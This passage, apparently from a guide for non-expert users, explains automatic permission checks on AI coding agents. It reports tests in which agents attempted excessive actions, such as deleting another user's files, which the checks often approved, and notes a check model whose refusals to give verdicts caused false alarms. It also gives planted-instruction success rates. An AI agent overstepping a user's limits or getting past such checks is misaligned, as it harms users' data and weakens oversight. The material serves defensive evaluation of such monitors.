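Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a test of planted instructions. With the check on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. But with permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, even without the check.

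### When the request leaves out the limits

The check does much worse when the user's request is vague. Ji and colleagues ran the first independent test of it, using 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. According to Yang and colleagues, the check approved most of the actions that went too far, and many actions that changed something bypassed it.

Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent tries to delete someone else's, and the check allows it.

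The three products' checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. They blocked legitimate actions about as often as excessive ones, so their verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. The verdicts were also inconsistent. Claude Code's check judged the same 24 excessive actions three times and approved 13, then 10, then 16.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex's check approved 77 of 84 excessive actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's check approved only one of the 24 with a stronger model, but this was because the model refused to give verdicts, which the software treats as a block. False alarms rose sharply as a result.

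Most of the errors had a simpler cause. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the same checks judged the same actions far better:

| Product | Excessive actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked | Effect of an approval on the odds that an action is excessive |
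|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | × 1.2 → × 0.1 |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | × 1.0 → × 0.2–0.3 |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | × 1.1 → × 0.2 |

(In each cell, the left-hand figure is for the original request and the right-hand figure is for the request with limits.)

In a separate comparison, nine models used as checks benefited from more information about the files only when the limits were stated. With the original requests, they approved 58% of excessive actions, and 62% when they could also read what earlier actions had returned. With the limits stated, they approved 9%, and 2% when they could also read the earlier results. Similarly, seeing `invoices/` in a list helps a reviewer only if they know that the invoices matter.

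The agents also behaved better. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three proposed an excessive action.

The bookkeeper could write such a sentence without knowing any commands: "You may change the program's code, but do not delete, move or change the invoices or the password file." This may not work as well as in the test, where the researchers took the limits from the answer key, because a real user might forget a folder. The agent could also fail to follow the instruction. But writing it takes only a few seconds, and it gives both the agent and the check a fact that neither could work out alone.

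### Acting on a block or a disagreement

Notice of a block usually goes to the agent first, so the bookkeeper may see nothing until repeated blocks make the software go back to asking for approval. The bookkeeper then has more reason than usual to read each prompt carefully, rather than click "allow" out of habit, because the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the check blocked.

Before answering a request for approval, the bookkeeper can ask what the check blocked and what the action would have deleted, sent or paid for. The answer may show that the agent has strayed from the task. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that his agent had strayed when the check stopped it, and that the check explained why. If the blocked action would have affected the invoices, the bookkeeper should refuse any other command that would do the same.

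When one reviewer calls a command safe and another calls it dangerous, the disagreement can be evidence of danger. In the earlier example, the first reviewer approved 93,500 commands out of 100,000. An independent second reviewer would object to 4,975 of those, of which 320 would be dangerous. A command with one "safe" and one "dangerous" verdict therefore has a 6.4% chance of being dangerous, about three times the chance before either review. A "dangerous" verdict outweighs a "safe" one here because these reviewers rarely object to safe commands.

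A risk of 6.4% is well above the 1% limit worked out earlier, so the bookkeeper should refuse. If a third independent reviewer also called the command safe, the risk would fall only to 1.4%, which is still above the limit, so going with the majority would be a mistake. Trying new chats until one approves would be worse. Even if their errors were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five chats would call a dangerous command safe.

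These figures assume that 2% of commands are dangerous. If only 0.1% were, the risk after the same disagreement would be about 0.3%, and allowing the command would be reasonable. Second opinions are therefore more useful for deletions and payments than for routine commands.

Asking each adviser what the other has got wrong often helps the bookkeeper more than weighing their verdicts. If the agent says the folder holds only clutter and the programmer says it holds invoices, the bookkeeper can open the folder and check. If they disagree only about what caused the fault, the invoices may not be at risk.

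A backup makes the disagreement matter less when the bookkeeper can't check anything that would settle it. Suppose the bookkeeper could restore the folder in an hour from a drive that the agent cannot reach. At a risk of 6.4%, allowing the command would then lose the bookkeeper about four minutes on average. Without a backup, if replacing the files took 100 hours, the average loss would be more than six hours.
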